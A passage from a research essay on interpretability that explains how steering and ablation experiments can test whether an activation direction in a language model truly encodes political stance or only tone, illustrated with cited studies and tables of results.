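Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output in the contexts tested, but not that the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding a direction may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature.

Shih and colleagues tested this on simple language tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They gave each model scrambled prompts, whose worked examples had the wrong answers, then steered it towards the right behaviour. The steering worked, but the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for a correct and a scrambled prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shrank the vector to the length of that difference, it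 had little effect. Replacing the activation at only the steered layer with the one from a correct prompt produced less than 2% of the improvement from replacing it at that layer and every remaining layer.

So a vector can reliably change the answer without recreating the activation that normally accompanies that answer. Anyone steering with an ideology direction could check for this by comparing the size of the added vector with the natural difference in activations between left-wing and right-wing texts, and by testing whether a vector of that natural size has any effect.

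Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after every move. They then edited its internal record of the current state but left the written one unchanged. In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited record 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly. So the edit had changed a value that later steps used, rather than just pushing the model towards one answer.

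Researchers could edit a model's activations along the remaining direction while it reads a neutral description of an imaginary voter, then ask how that voter would vote on several bills. The set should include some bills that conservatives favour and some they oppose. If the direction represents political position, the effect of the edit should depend on each bill's content, whereas a direction that represents approval or anger should shift the answers the same way on every bill.

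Tam's two papers may describe a case where steering works along a direction that the model normally doesn't use. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produces partisan text when steered, but lists arguments from both sides when not steered. Tam compared it with the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Scores for the 84 sentence openings ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model. The five policy features Tam had identified were active on some of the openings in the base model but inactive in the Instruct model. Tam concludes that the instruction and preference training left the partisan direction in place but cut its connection to the output.

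Tam acknowledges that scores along the direction may not have a partisan meaning in the base model, because the direction came from the Instruct model.

Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because a corrected direction that no longer steers the model may still be a good measure of stance. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in a model's activations but did not line up with its output, and steering towards them had no effect.

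### Ablation

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. While the model writes, the researcher removes each activation's component along it:

h' = h − (h·d)d

where d has length 1. If the direction carries stance, differences in stance should shrink while tone and fluency stay the same. The prompts have to produce a stance in the first place, since a model that already gives both sides has none to lose. One option is to ask for a liberal and a conservative answer to each question and measure how much closer their positions become. Ablating random directions provides the comparison.

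Tam's ablations had uneven results. After ablation, Llama 3.1 described Bernie Sanders in neutral biographical terms but called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing. Tam describes the results for repealing Obamacare and enlarging the Supreme Court as left-leaning, although the published completion about the Court calls the idea a disaster for democracy, which is more typical of conservatives. The published examples show the model's output after ablation and after steering each way, but not its output without intervention, so we can't tell from them how much the ablation changed.

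Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean. The model's bias may be spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or later layers may restore what the ablation removed. A fourth possibility is that a score of zero isn't neutral. The openings in *The Neutral Mask* had an average score of 0.169, so removing the whole component moves the model away from its usual state. Setting the score to its average would be a less disruptive test.

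Ablating a contaminated direction can also produce a large change in stance for the wrong reason. The table shows what happens to the stance component of each text in the illustration:

| Text | Before | After ablating the uncorrected direction | After ablating the stance axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| right-wing, negative tone | +1 | −1.04 | 0 |
| right-wing, positive tone | +1 | +1.94 | 0 |
| left-wing, negative tone | −1 | −1.94 | 0 |
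| left-wing, positive tone | −1 | +1.04 | 0 |

Ablating the uncorrected direction moves the angry right-wing text to the left and the cheerful left-wing text to the right. Stance then varies with tone, and 45% of the original left-right difference remains among texts of the same tone. A researcher who saw only that many positions had changed might mistake the direction for a good representation of ideology. Ablating the stance axis instead sets every text's stance to zero and leaves its tone unchanged.

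A second ablation can check the correction. The researcher removes only the component that projection subtracted from the ideology direction, and raters judge the output. If the correction is sound, tone should become more neutral and stance should stay the same. In the illustration, where the tone direction came from the same skewed texts, this ablation removes nearly all the tone but also moves each text's stance by about 0.3. A similar shift in real output would suggest that the tone direction also captured some political stance.

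High classification accuracy does not guarantee that ablating a direction will be useful. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to ablate. Automatic judges in the same paper scored degenerate text in opposite ways, which is another reason to rate only coherent output. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use the direction alongside others that carry the same information.

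### Which result rules out which explanation

| Result | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in all four cells of a crossed set | The direction mainly reads tone | It reads each side's favourite arguments |
| Equally accurate after a change of government | It reads attack and defence | It reads a manner that a party keeps in both roles |
| Accurate on crossed texts about unseen issues | It reads the vocabulary of the training issues | It reads party or group identity |
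| Correct order within both parties | It reads only the party label | It reads members' reputations |
| Steering moves stance far more than tone, and more than the controls do | It has no influence on the positions a model writes | The model normally relies on something else |
| Ablation shrinks differences in stance but leaves tone alone | The model doesn't need it for these prompts | Other prompts depend on other directions |
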